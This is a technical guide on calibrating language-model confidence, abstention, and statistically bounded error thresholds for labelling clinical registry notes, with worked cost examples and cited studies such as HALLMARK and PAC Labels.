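Clustered confidence scores limit how finely a registry can set its threshold. If a model gives half the notes a confidence of exactly 0.95, the registry must accept all of those notes or none. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect fabricated references in bibliographies. Replacing the default threshold with the best possible one raised F1 by less than 0.35 points out of 100 for seven of eight models.

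### Agreement over repeated runs

If the model's answers vary from run to run, the registry can label each note ten times and measure agreement as the share of runs that give the most common label. Eight "ductal" and two "lobular" labels give an agreement of 0.8. The registry can also compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of runs for each label. It is 0 when all runs agree and 0.50 in this example. For free-text answers, researchers first group the answers by meaning, then compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Grouping is unnecessary with a fixed list of labels.

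Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and they still give a coarse score. A model that would choose the same label 90% of the time will do so in all ten runs about 35% of the time, so many moderately doubtful notes will look certain. Agreement between runs also doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time. If the prompt leads it to misread a codebook rule, all ten runs may misread it the same way.

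Repeated runs can nevertheless separate right answers from wrong ones much better than token probabilities can. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals on small models answering factual questions, with the same number of answers declined under each. On average, 85% of the answers declined using semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated runs, were wrong, compared with 59% of those declined using average token probability. Part of the trouble with token probabilities in free text is that the same answer can be worded in many ways, so the gap may be smaller for coding.

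### Disagreement between models

A registry can run two or more models on the same note, paying the fees for each, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement can reflect an ambiguous note as well as a mistake, and agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

Kim and colleagues give another example of shared errors. They asked three models to judge 80 fabricated references and 52 real ones that the benchmark had once wrongly listed as fabricated. The majority verdict, with "uncertain" counted as "fabricated", was right on 97.5% of the fabricated references but only 33% of the real ones, so it would have confirmed most of the benchmark's mistakes.

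Weak models can also make a panel worse. A majority vote of 12 models caught 78% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 19% of real ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone caught 92% and wrongly flagged 16%. A registry will probably learn more from two strong models built by different companies than from a large panel of whatever models are available.

### Checking quoted evidence

The registry can also require the model to copy out the words that support its label. Ordinary software then checks that the quotation appears in the note, which takes almost no compute and catches invented quotations. A second model sees only the quotation, the label and the codebook rule, and classifies the quotation as supporting the label, contradicting it or leaving it open. This step takes little compute because the second model reads a sentence or two instead of the whole note. Trials in medicine have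 tested versions of this check.

When software can verify something exactly, its result should override the model's judgment. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the findings of a rule-based tool that compares references with bibliographic databases. The tool alone caught 98.5% of references with the wrong authors, while GPT-5.1 caught 44.8% without the tool's findings and only 47.8% with them. GPT-5.1 tended to treat the mismatches as database errors.

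The order of the checks also affected how many real references were flagged. When Sonnet 4.6 could call the tool as it chose, the combination caught 99% of fabricated references but flagged 43% of real ones. When the tool ran first and passed on only the references it could not settle, the system again caught 99% and flagged 3.7% of real ones. Kim and colleagues built the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat that result as an upper bound.

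A quotation check works badly for labels that rest on missing information. No single sentence in a note proves that perineural invasion is "not documented", so the second model has to search the whole note for contrary evidence. The check also cannot catch a quotation that is real but out of date, such as a preliminary diagnosis that a later paragraph corrects. The check's result has only three levels, so the check works best alongside a finer score.

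### A "cannot determine" option

Adding "cannot determine" to the list of labels is easy, but the model then sets the threshold for abstaining, and small changes in wording can shift that threshold considerably.

Kim and colleagues tested four versions of a prompt on four models, using the same 150 references each time. Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on 2.0% of references under two of the versions, 4.7% under the default and 8.7% when the prompt encouraged abstention. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 0% under the default to 19.3% with the encouraging prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not answer "uncertain" under any version.

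The wording also changed the other answers. When encouraged to abstain, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 1.5% of real references instead of 12.1%, but it also detected only 66.7% of fabricated ones instead of 90.9%, excluding uncertain cases. The number of "uncertain" answers rose by only six, so the model must have called most of the fabricated references it no longer detected valid. A registry that changes one sentence about abstention should therefore retest its labels as well as the number of abstentions.

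Models also differ in how readily they decline when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models, measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 30/40, or 75%. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to tests that do not penalise wrong answers.

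The rates vary widely, even among leading models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model can achieve a low rate without being a good coder, by declining nearly everything it would get wrong along with much that it would get right. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Another limitation is that the test measures recall of facts, whereas a registry's model is given the note to read. The rates are most useful as a warning that some models may seldom use a "cannot determine" option.

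Some blank responses come from the provider's safety filter. Kim and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 returned empty responses to the same five of 152 genuine biomedical references, all on virology or immunology. The saved results did not distinguish these responses from ordinary technical failures. A registry should store the reason the service gives for ending each response, so it can tell a filtered note from a failed call.

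### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain. R-Tuning finds questions that the model cannot answer and trains it to reply that it does not know. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

A model trained to abstain is hard to compare with a threshold because its coverage is fixed. A model that labels 5% of notes with 99% accuracy isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that labels 80% with 90% accuracy, since the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared trained models with thresholds set to give exactly the same coverage. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table shows average selective risk.

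| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold on semantic entropy | Model trained only for accuracy, with a threshold on a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL did better than a threshold on the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separated two ways of reducing errors. Let W be the number of labels that the original model gets wrong, F the net number that training corrects, D the number of wrong labels that the system declines and A the number it accepts. Then

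$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{W - F - D}{A}.$$

Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 notes. A threshold declines 200 notes, including 120 of the mislabeled ones, which leaves 80 errors among 800 accepted labels, or 10%. A trained model also declines 200 notes, including 120 that were mislabeled, but it corrects 24 of the remaining 80 errors, which leaves 56, or 7%. The trained model produces better labels but is no better at choosing which notes to decline.

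TruthRL's advantage was of this kind. Of the answers it declined to give, 84.3% would have been wrong, almost the same as the 84.6% for semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models only to answer correctly, then used a threshold on a probe to decide when to abstain. Average risk was 1.5 points lower with this method than with TruthRL across three versions of TruthRL's abstention reward.

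The threshold also let them control coverage. Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. A registry that relied on such a reward to send fewer notes to its experts might have to retrain the model and still not get the coverage it wanted.

The study did not test larger models or coding from documents, but its results give a registry little reason to train a model to abstain when it could put the same effort into better labels and keep an adjustable threshold. The uncertainty score needs to be re-evaluated after any training, because training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1.

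### Models that return a distribution over the labels

A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of options and returns a choice, a probability for each option and a confidence score, without writing any text. The first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, came out in September 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki compared it with the 19 language models on the same tasks, which ranged from detecting figures of speech to judging the political slant of news articles.

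Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of F1. The best language model cost a median of 44 times as much. Jev always returned a valid option, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an unusable answer on 266 of 498 items in a pilot task on implicit hate speech. A system that extracts labels from free text has to count unusable answers separately from abstentions.

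Jev's median ECE was 0.157, which made it better calibrated than the stated confidence of 16 of the 19 language models but worse than that of the three Claude models at the top of the earlier table. On the median task, Jev gave 38% of items a confidence of at least 0.9 and labeled 81.5% of those correctly. Ibrahim and Zaki had set a target of 85% accuracy on such items in advance, and six of the 14 tasks met it. Jev's confident labels were right 97.5% of the time on figurative language but 61.1% of the time on predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

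The worst failure was on the empathy task, which involved labeling how far replies in online mental-health support explore the other person's feelings. Jev was confident on 78% of items and right on only 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. The three labels were equally common, but Jev chose "none" for 85% of the replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash made much the same mistake.

None of the 19 language models scored above 31.4 F1 on this task, but a smaller, older model that earlier researchers had trained on labelled examples scored 71.6. The annotators had probably applied a standard that a model could learn from examples but that the prompt did not convey. If so, Jev's confidence was in its answer to a different question, and the remedy would be to improve the codebook or add some examples, rather than to try another uncertainty score.

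Jev's ECE on a task about features of Indian English was 0.063, the lowest of any model in the main comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected calibration to worsen on this task too. Neither result would have been easy to predict without labelled data.

Jev worked better as the first stage of a cascade, in which it kept its confident labels and passed the rest to a language model:

- With a threshold of 0.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second stage, median accuracy was 67.4%, against 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost.
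- With a threshold of 0.5 and Haiku 4.5, it was 63.9%, against 62.2% for Haiku alone, at 27% of the cost.
- With a threshold of 0.5 and the cheap open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, it was 63.8%, against 62.6% for Gemma alone. The saving was small and would disappear if Jev's price doubled.

The cascades could beat the second model alone because the two models made mistakes on different items.

These savings matter to someone with millions of social-media posts, but much less to the registry. The most expensive model in the study, Fable 5.1, cost $7.90 per 1,000 items, less than the $12 cost of one review. Even if long clinical notes cost 20 times as much, labelling 1,000 of them would cost about the same as 13 reviews. If the registry accepted Jev's labels at 0.9 and reviewed the other 62%, it would pay about $7,500 in review fees per 1,000 notes. It should choose the model and signal that leave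 the fewest errors and reviews, and largely ignore the model's fee.

### Choosing a signal for each variable

The registry can reuse the 200 notes that its registrars coded to measure agreement, once they have settled the disputes. For each variable, it should collect several signals on every note, such as the model's stated confidence, its agreement over ten runs, a second model's label and the result of a quotation check. With open-weight models, it can add label probabilities.

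Checking the first 50 notes costs $600, at $12 a note, and is enough to detect severe overconfidence. On a variable like empathy, the model would label about 39 of them with a confidence of at least 0.9. About 15 of those labels would be right, compared with at least 35 expected from a well-calibrated score. If a variable fails this check, the registry should look for a problem in the prompt or codebook before trying other signals.

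For the remaining variables, the most useful comparison is selective risk at the coverage the registry expects to use. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of the 200 notes, and the registry wants to accept 160 labels. Choosing them by stated confidence leaves eight errors, and choosing them by agreement over ten runs leaves six. On 10,000 notes, that difference would amount to 100 errors, or $20,000, far more than the extra runs are likely to cost. But a difference of two errors in the sample could easily be due to chance. With only 20 errors, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.13.

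When two signals perform similarly, comparing them costs less if experts label only the notes that one signal accepts and the other rejects. Suppose each signal accepts 8,000 of the 10,000 notes, and both accept 7,400 of the same notes. The comparison then depends on the 600 notes that only the first signal accepts and the 600 that only the second accepts. Experts could label 100 from each group for $2,400. If they find that the model mislabeled 30 in the first group and 15 in the second, using the second signal would avoid about 90 errors, worth $18,000.

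To use Chow's rule, the registry also has to rescale the chosen score. For each variable separately, it should fit T on half the sample and check calibration on the other half, because a fit usually looks better on the notes that produced it.

Low-agreement variables need an extra test, because a model's confidence may not reflect how much experts disagree. Ibrahim and Zaki had five annotators' scores for each item in a politeness task. Across six models, the correlation between confidence and the spread of those scores was never stronger than 0.14, and where it was statistically significant, the models were slightly more confident on items that divided the annotators. Disagreement between models may suit these variables better, because it rose with human disagreement in Nakamura and colleagues' study. The registry can check whether models also disagree more on the notes that its registrars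 originally coded differently.

After choosing a signal, the registry should record the exact prompt, model version and settings. The score may still change over time if an outside company runs the model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the share of real references that Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September under the same model name. The registry should also draw new notes for setting the threshold, because the signal that did best on the first 200 notes may have done so partly by chance.

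## Setting the threshold so that the error rate is bounded

Once the registry has an uncertainty score for a variable, it needs a threshold. It has experts label a random sample of notes, the threshold-setting sample, and compares their labels with the model's. Suppose it wants a selective risk of at most 5%, a target it could have worked out from its prices for errors and reviews. It then has to use a few hundred labelled notes to judge whether a threshold will meet that target on thousands of notes that no expert will read.

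### Why the risk-coverage curve is optimistic

The obvious method is to draw the risk-coverage curve for the sample and pick the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate stays within the target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this on language models that judge which of two answers is better. A judgment counts as right if it matches the majority of human annotators. In each of 1,000 runs, they set the threshold on 500 labelled cases and measured the error rate on other cases. With GPT-4 as the judge, the error rate met the target in 47.5% of runs on one data set and 54.4% on another.

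A success rate near one half is expected because the true error rate is about as likely to lie above the observed rate as below it. Searching for the loosest threshold adds bias, since it favours thresholds whose samples happened to contain few errors. If a threshold has a true error rate of 6%, 100 accepted notes will contain five or fewer errors 44% of the time. At a true rate of 8%, this still happens 18% of the time.

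### Checking a single threshold

The simplest sound check is to fix the threshold first, then test it on new notes drawn at random from those whose labels the registry would accept. If the true error rate is b, the chance of finding no errors in n such notes is (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 5% and n = 59, that chance is 4.8%. So if experts find no errors in 59 accepted notes, the registry can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a threshold with a higher error rate would pass this check in fewer than 5% of samples.

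To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, reviewers must check 59 notes and find no errors, which costs $708 at $12 a review. A 1% limit requires 299 notes with no errors and costs $3,588. Twenty error-free notes would only show that the error rate is below 13.9%.

If the sample contains k errors, the upper limit b at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

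| Errors found | Accepted notes needed for a 5% limit | Accepted notes needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest sample takes the least work to check but rejects many good thresholds. With a true error rate of 2%, 59 notes are free of errors only 30% of the time, while 208 notes contain five or fewer errors about 76% of the time. The registry has to choose the sample size before it sees any results. If it drew a second batch of 59 notes whenever the first failed, a threshold with a 5% error rate would pass almost 10% of the time.

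### Searching for a threshold

The registry usually wants the loosest threshold that is safe, so it has to test several. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a procedure for this in 2017:

1. Sort the labelled cases by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list and count the errors among the cases it accepts.
3. Calculate the upper limit on the error rate with the formula above, but with a smaller number than 0.05 on the right-hand side.
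4. Loosen the threshold if the limit is below the target and tighten it otherwise. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one case.

The third step uses a smaller number to allow for the repeated tests. The chance that at least one of several limits is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Halving the list each time keeps the number of tests small. With 200 labelled notes there are eight tests, and a threshold with no errors among its accepted notes must accept at least 99 notes to pass, compared with 162 if the registry divided the 5% among all 200 possible thresholds.

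They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, with a network that was wrong on 6.5% of images. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and allowed a 0.1% chance that the error bound would not hold. With a target error rate of 1%, the network labelled 78.6% of the remaining images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a 5% target, it labelled 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%. The search returns an upper limit on the error rate along with the threshold, and the user has to check that limit because it can be well above the target if the confidence score ranks errors badly.

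Jung and colleagues run every test at the full 5% instead of dividing the 5% among the tests. They list the thresholds in advance, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. The search can then end on a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

Suppose the registry labels 300 notes and lists five thresholds.

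| Notes accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 250 | 9 | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 20 | 6.7% | not tested |

The registry should choose the third threshold, which accepts two thirds of the notes. It would have chosen the fourth if it had read the threshold off the curve, and stopped at the second if it had divided the 5% among all five thresholds. The strictest threshold has to accept at least 59 notes, because with fewer it fails even without errors and the search ends immediately.

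A third option is to choose one threshold using part of the labelled sample and test only that one on the rest. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that this needs no correction, and the method certified a threshold in 12 of 20 random splits of its data. The guarantee covers the complete system as it stood before the test, so if the registry later changes the prompt, the model or the uncertainty score, it has to test the threshold again.

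### Model judges with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues used the ordered test to set confidence thresholds for a chain of three judges. Mistral-7B, a small model, judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low, the case went to GPT-4. The system abstained when GPT-4's confidence was too low as well.

On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80% agreement, the chain of three models judged 77.6% of cases and met the target in 90.5% of runs, consistent with the method's 90% guarantee. It cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for every case. All three models are now old, but the procedure works with any model.

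The chain also tended to decline cases that people disagreed on. In a test with a higher target, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on the declined cases, compared with 90% on the others. A registry could use such a chain to check one model's labels with another, but it would still need human labels to set the thresholds.

### Limiting the errors in the whole table

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, limit the total error in a finished data set that combines model labels with expert labels. Their method is known as PAC Labels. Let U be a label's uncertainty score and n the number of notes in the whole data set. If the model labels every note with a score of u or less and experts label the others correctly, the total error is

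$$L(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{model label } i \text{ is wrong}\}\;\mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}.$$

The registry would apply the method like this:

1. The model labels all 10,000 notes and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of 500 notes.
3. For each threshold, the registry counts the notes in the sample whose model labels it would accept and which are wrong. It divides by 500 and calculates an upper limit on L(u) at 95% confidence.
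4. Starting from the strictest threshold, it moves to looser ones until the upper limit first exceeds 5%, and uses the last threshold before that.
5. Experts label every note that the threshold declines.

With the exact binomial formula, the registry can loosen the threshold until the accepted labels are wrong for 16 of the 500 notes. The usual normal approximation would allow 18, but it is unreliable when errors are few.

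The method tests thousands of thresholds without a correction because L(u) can only rise as the threshold loosens. Accepting another label adds either an error or nothing, while the denominator stays at 10,000. The total error therefore crosses 5% only once, and the search can choose a threshold beyond that crossing only if the upper limit at the crossing is wrong. Selective risk can cross its target more than once, because accepting another correct label lowers it. An unlucky early error can therefore stop an ordered search for a selective-risk threshold too soon.

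Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text-labelling tasks, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence, with a target error rate of 5%. The last two columns show the results when they instead accepted every label with a stated confidence above 90%.

| Task | GPT-4o's error rate on all texts | Expert labels saved by PAC Labels | Total error, 95th percentile of runs | Expert labels saved by the 90% rule | Total error under the 90% rule |
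|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |

PAC Labels met the target on all three tasks, and the fixed rule met it on one. The savings were small because GPT-4o was often wrong and its confidence scores did not separate its errors well from its correct labels. Better scores increase the savings. On the political-bias task, Candès and colleagues trained a router that sent each article to GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated how uncertain the resulting label was. This saved 41.6% of expert labels, compared with 13.8% for GPT-4o alone and 8.4% for Claude alone. Training the router requires a separate set of labelled cases.

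### Routing among two models and an expert

Zeng and colleagues extend this approach with HyPAC, which sets two thresholds on one uncertainty score. A cheap model labels the notes that score below the first threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those that score between the two, and people label the rest. HyPAC calculates an upper limit on the total error for each pair of thresholds and chooses the cheapest pair whose limit meets the target.

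Adding the reasoning model lowered the cost on some tasks but made little difference on others. On programming problems, HyPAC cut the cost by 86.5% compared with using people for everything, while PAC Labels cut it by 62.1% with only the cheap model and 75.3% with only the reasoning model. On general-knowledge questions, HyPAC saved 49.4%, compared with 49.0% for the cheap model with people.

These percentages depend on Zeng and colleagues' artificial assumption that a human label costs as much as generating 32,768 tokens. Model fees are tiny compared with the $12 cost of a review, so the registry would do better to run the stronger model on every note and set a single threshold.

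HyPAC's guarantee relies on total error rising with either threshold. But with two thresholds, many pairs lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the search picks the cheapest pair that passes. A cautious registry would test the chosen pair again on new notes.

### Comparing new labels with known errors

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, called Conformal Labeling. It limits the false labelling rate, the average share of wrong labels among those accepted. It first measures how confident the model was when it was wrong.

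Suppose experts have labelled n notes, and the model was wrong on n₀ of them. For each new label, let a be the number of those known errors on which the model was more confident than it is on the new label. Ignoring ties, the new label's p-value is

$$p = \frac{a + V}{n_0 + 1},$$

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means that the model is more confident in the new label than it was in nearly all its known errors. If the new label is wrong, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of errors, so its p-value is below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

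The second step decides how many labels to accept. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses, sorts the p-values of the m new labels from smallest to largest. Huang and colleagues add a correction and look for the largest j that satisfies

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha\, j}{m}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n_0+1},$$

where α is the target. They then accept the j labels with the smallest p-values.

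Suppose the registry has 200 labelled notes with 20 errors, 1,000 new notes and a 5% target. Any new label with higher confidence than all 20 known errors has a p-value of at most 1/21, or 0.0476. For j = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0479, so if at least 100 new labels have higher confidence than every known error, the procedure accepts all of those labels.

One error in 200 labelled notes corresponds to about five in 1,000 new ones, and five errors among 100 accepted labels is an error rate of 5%. The procedure adds one to the count of known errors. To accept labels less confident than one of the known errors, it must therefore accept about 200 labels in total, plus about 100 for each further known error. If 700 new labels were more confident than all but six of the known errors, it would accept all 700.

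The correction is needed because the standard procedure is too strict when most labels are right. Without it, a 5% target would in effect become 0.5% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time. In the example, the registry would then need 953 labels, instead of 100, with higher confidence than every known error. On a set of mathematics problems with a 5% target, the standard procedure kept 0.1% of the correct labels, and the corrected one kept 94.8%.

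### What each procedure promises

The three kinds of guarantee sound alike but allow very different results. Suppose the registry has 10,000 notes, accepts the model's labels on 2,000 of them and sends the other 8,000 notes to experts.

| Procedure | What a 5% limit means | Wrong labels allowed among the model's 2,000 | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's search, or the ordered test | Selective risk is at most 5% | About 100 | Holds for at least 95% of threshold-setting samples |
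| PAC Labels or HyPAC | At most 5% of the finished table is wrong | Up to 500, or 25% | Holds for at least 95% of samples |
| Conformal Labeling | Accepted labels are wrong at most 5% of the time on average | About 100 on average | Holds on average, but not in every run |

The political-bias task shows the gap between total error and selective risk. Under the 90% confidence rule, total error was 3.0%, well within the target. All of those errors were among the 17.8% of labels that came from GPT-4o, so about 17% of its accepted labels were wrong.

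Huang and colleagues also ran PAC Labels with a 5% target and measured the errors among the accepted labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 6.9% were wrong, compared with 4.9% for Conformal Labeling. On a set of photographs with a weaker model, the figures were 12.9% and 5.0%. PAC Labels was not designed to control this error rate, so these results don't mean the method failed. But a researcher who used only the accepted labels would have had a higher error rate than the 5% target.

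Conformal Labeling's average error rate can also be a poor guide to a single run. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 10% target, the error rate among accepted labels exceeded the target in 48% of runs, but only one run in ten went over 11.4%. With 100 labelled cases, one run in ten went over 13.9%.

The difference is clearest when the labelled sample contains no errors. With a 5% target, the formula then accepts every new label if the registry has labelled at least 19 notes. But 19 error-free notes show only that the error rate is below 14.6% at 95% confidence. The average error rate still stays within the target because the procedure accepts fewer labels when the sample contains more errors.

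The firmer guarantee lowers coverage somewhat. On medical exam questions with a target error rate of 10%, Conformal Labeling accepted 55.2% of the labels from Llama 3.1 70B, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accepted 47.6%, even with a permitted failure rate of 20%.

The ordered test suits a registry that codes each variable once, because the registry has only one result to rely on. Conformal Labeling suits an organisation that labels hundreds of similar batches and cares about the average error rate across them. PAC Labels suits analysts who will use the whole table, provided the registry also reports the selective risk. If most of the model's 2,000 labels came from one hospital, a quarter of that hospital's data could be wrong even though the whole table met its target.

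### Conformal risk control and its limits

Conformal risk control is a general method for choosing a threshold so that the average of some loss stays below a target. Suppose the loss is 1 when the registry accepts a wrong label and 0 otherwise. If k of the n labelled notes have accepted labels that are wrong, the method allows any threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the standard method limits the loss over all cases, not the error rate among the accepted ones. With 200 notes and a 5% target, the method allows nine errors whether it accepts 180 labels or 40. The error rate among accepted labels would be 5% in the first case and 22.5% in the second.

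The method is harder to apply to selective risk because the standard proof needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold loosens. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore offers a guarantee that holds only as the sample becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that approximate control is possible if the sample is large compared with the number of thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a bound that can exceed the target by an amount roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the excess takes about four times as many labels. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an explicit safety margin. For a registry that sets one threshold per variable,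 the ordered binomial test is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

No statistical method can rescue a model that makes too many errors. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that a system must decline. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the target is α, then

$$\text{share declined} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

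The formula describes the case where the uncertainty score is perfect and the system declines only wrong labels. If the model is wrong on 20% of notes and the target is 5%, the registry has to decline at least 15.8% of the notes. With a real score, the system also declines some correct labels, so the share will be higher.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target error rate, using six open-weight models. With targets of 20% or lower, only 51 to 80 of them produced a certified threshold, depending on the statistical bound. In the main run, none of the certified thresholds led to an error rate above its target on the test data. On a set of factual questions that the models got wrong 80% of the time, no combination produced a certified threshold. Looser targets helped, but even with a target of 40%, only 19% of the combinations on classification tasks produced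 one.

The search procedure probably contributed to these low counts. It started from the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 cases and stopped at the first failure. With a 10% target, a threshold that accepts fewer than 150 cases cannot pass under the simplest of Kotte's bounds, even if every label is right. A search using this bound that started below 150 cases would have stopped immediately. The registry should start with a threshold that accepts enough notes to have a good chance of passing.

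A test that rarely passes anything can also be wrong in most of the cases where it does pass something, as Balaji (2026) describes in *Certified by Abstention*. A threshold with a true error rate of 6% passes the 59-note check only 2.6% of the time, so the check's guarantee holds, but every one of those passes is wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure certified a bad threshold in at most 0.3% of all samples, but those made up as much as 69% of the samples in which it certified anything. If a variable's error rate seems high and one threshold only just passes, the registry should repeat the check on new notes before relying on that threshold.

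### Many variables and rare labels

The problem grows when the registry tests many variables. Suppose it checks 50, of which 40 have an error rate of exactly 5% and ten have a rate of 1%. With 59 notes for each, about two of the 40 will pass by luck, along with five or six of the ten that meet the standard. About a quarter of the certified variables would therefore not meet it.

To be 95% confident in all 50 results at once, the registry can divide the 5% by 50 and test each variable at the 0.1% level. Each variable then needs 135 error-free notes instead of 59. For a test this strict, the registry should use a larger sample that allows a few errors, because even a variable with a 1% error rate would get through 135 notes without an error only 26% of the time.

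A low average error rate across all variables does not guarantee a low error rate for each one. If 49 variables had an error rate of 1% and the last was wrong half the time, the average would be only about 2%.

A low overall error rate can also hide errors on rare labels. Suppose 3% of notes describe perineural invasion. A model that always answers "absent" has an error rate of 3% and meets a 5% limit, but it misses every case. The registry should therefore set a separate limit for each label the model assigns.

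Sampling at random from all the notes is a wasteful way to do this. If a better model enters "present" on 300 of the 10,000 notes, the registry would have to draw almost 2,000 notes to get 59 of those 300, at a cost of about $23,600. Drawing 59 directly from the 300 would cost $708, and having experts review all 300 would cost $3,600.

Checking for missed cases is harder. If experts find no errors in 299 notes that the model labelled "absent", the error rate for that label is below 1%. But across 9,700 notes, that could still mean up to 97 missed cases, a large number compared with the 300 that the model found. To lower the limit to 0.1%, experts would have to check about 3,000 notes without finding an error, which would cost $36,000. A registry that cannot afford this should send experts more of the doubtful "absent" notes and publish the weaker limit.

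Huang and colleagues found that Conformal Labeling kept the error rate within its 10% target for all MMLU subjects combined, but exceeded the target in machine learning. Applying the method to each subject separately fixed this, but each subject then needed its own labelled cases.

### When the reference labels are wrong

All these guarantees count a model label as wrong when it differs from the reference label. If experts make independent mistakes on 3% of notes, a perfect model will match them on all 59 notes only 17% of the time. The check is then too strict, and the registry will send experts many notes that the model labelled correctly.

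Mistakes that the model and the experts share make the measured error rate too low. If both misread the same 5% of accepted notes in the same way, those labels are counted as correct. The registry could then certify a 5% limit when almost 10% of the accepted labels were wrong.

PAC Labels and HyPAC also do not count the experts' own errors in the finished table. If experts label 8,000 notes and are wrong on 3% of them, they add 240 errors, so the registry would have to limit the model to 260 errors instead of 500 to keep the whole table's error rate within 5%.

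The registry can reduce these problems by asking a second expert to settle every disagreement in the threshold-setting sample, without saying which label came from the model. The second expert should also check a random selection of notes on which the model and the first expert agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured error rate but never raise it, and it misses the notes that both labeled wrongly in the same way.

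Even this may not be enough for a variable on which experts often disagree, such as "reason treatment stopped", because a perfect model would almost never pass a 5% check against one expert's labels.

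## Handing declined cases to experts

A threshold declines the notes the model is most likely to get wrong, and people often find the same notes hard. A registry that plans staffing from its registrars' speed and accuracy on ordinary notes will probably hire too few people and expect too few mistakes.

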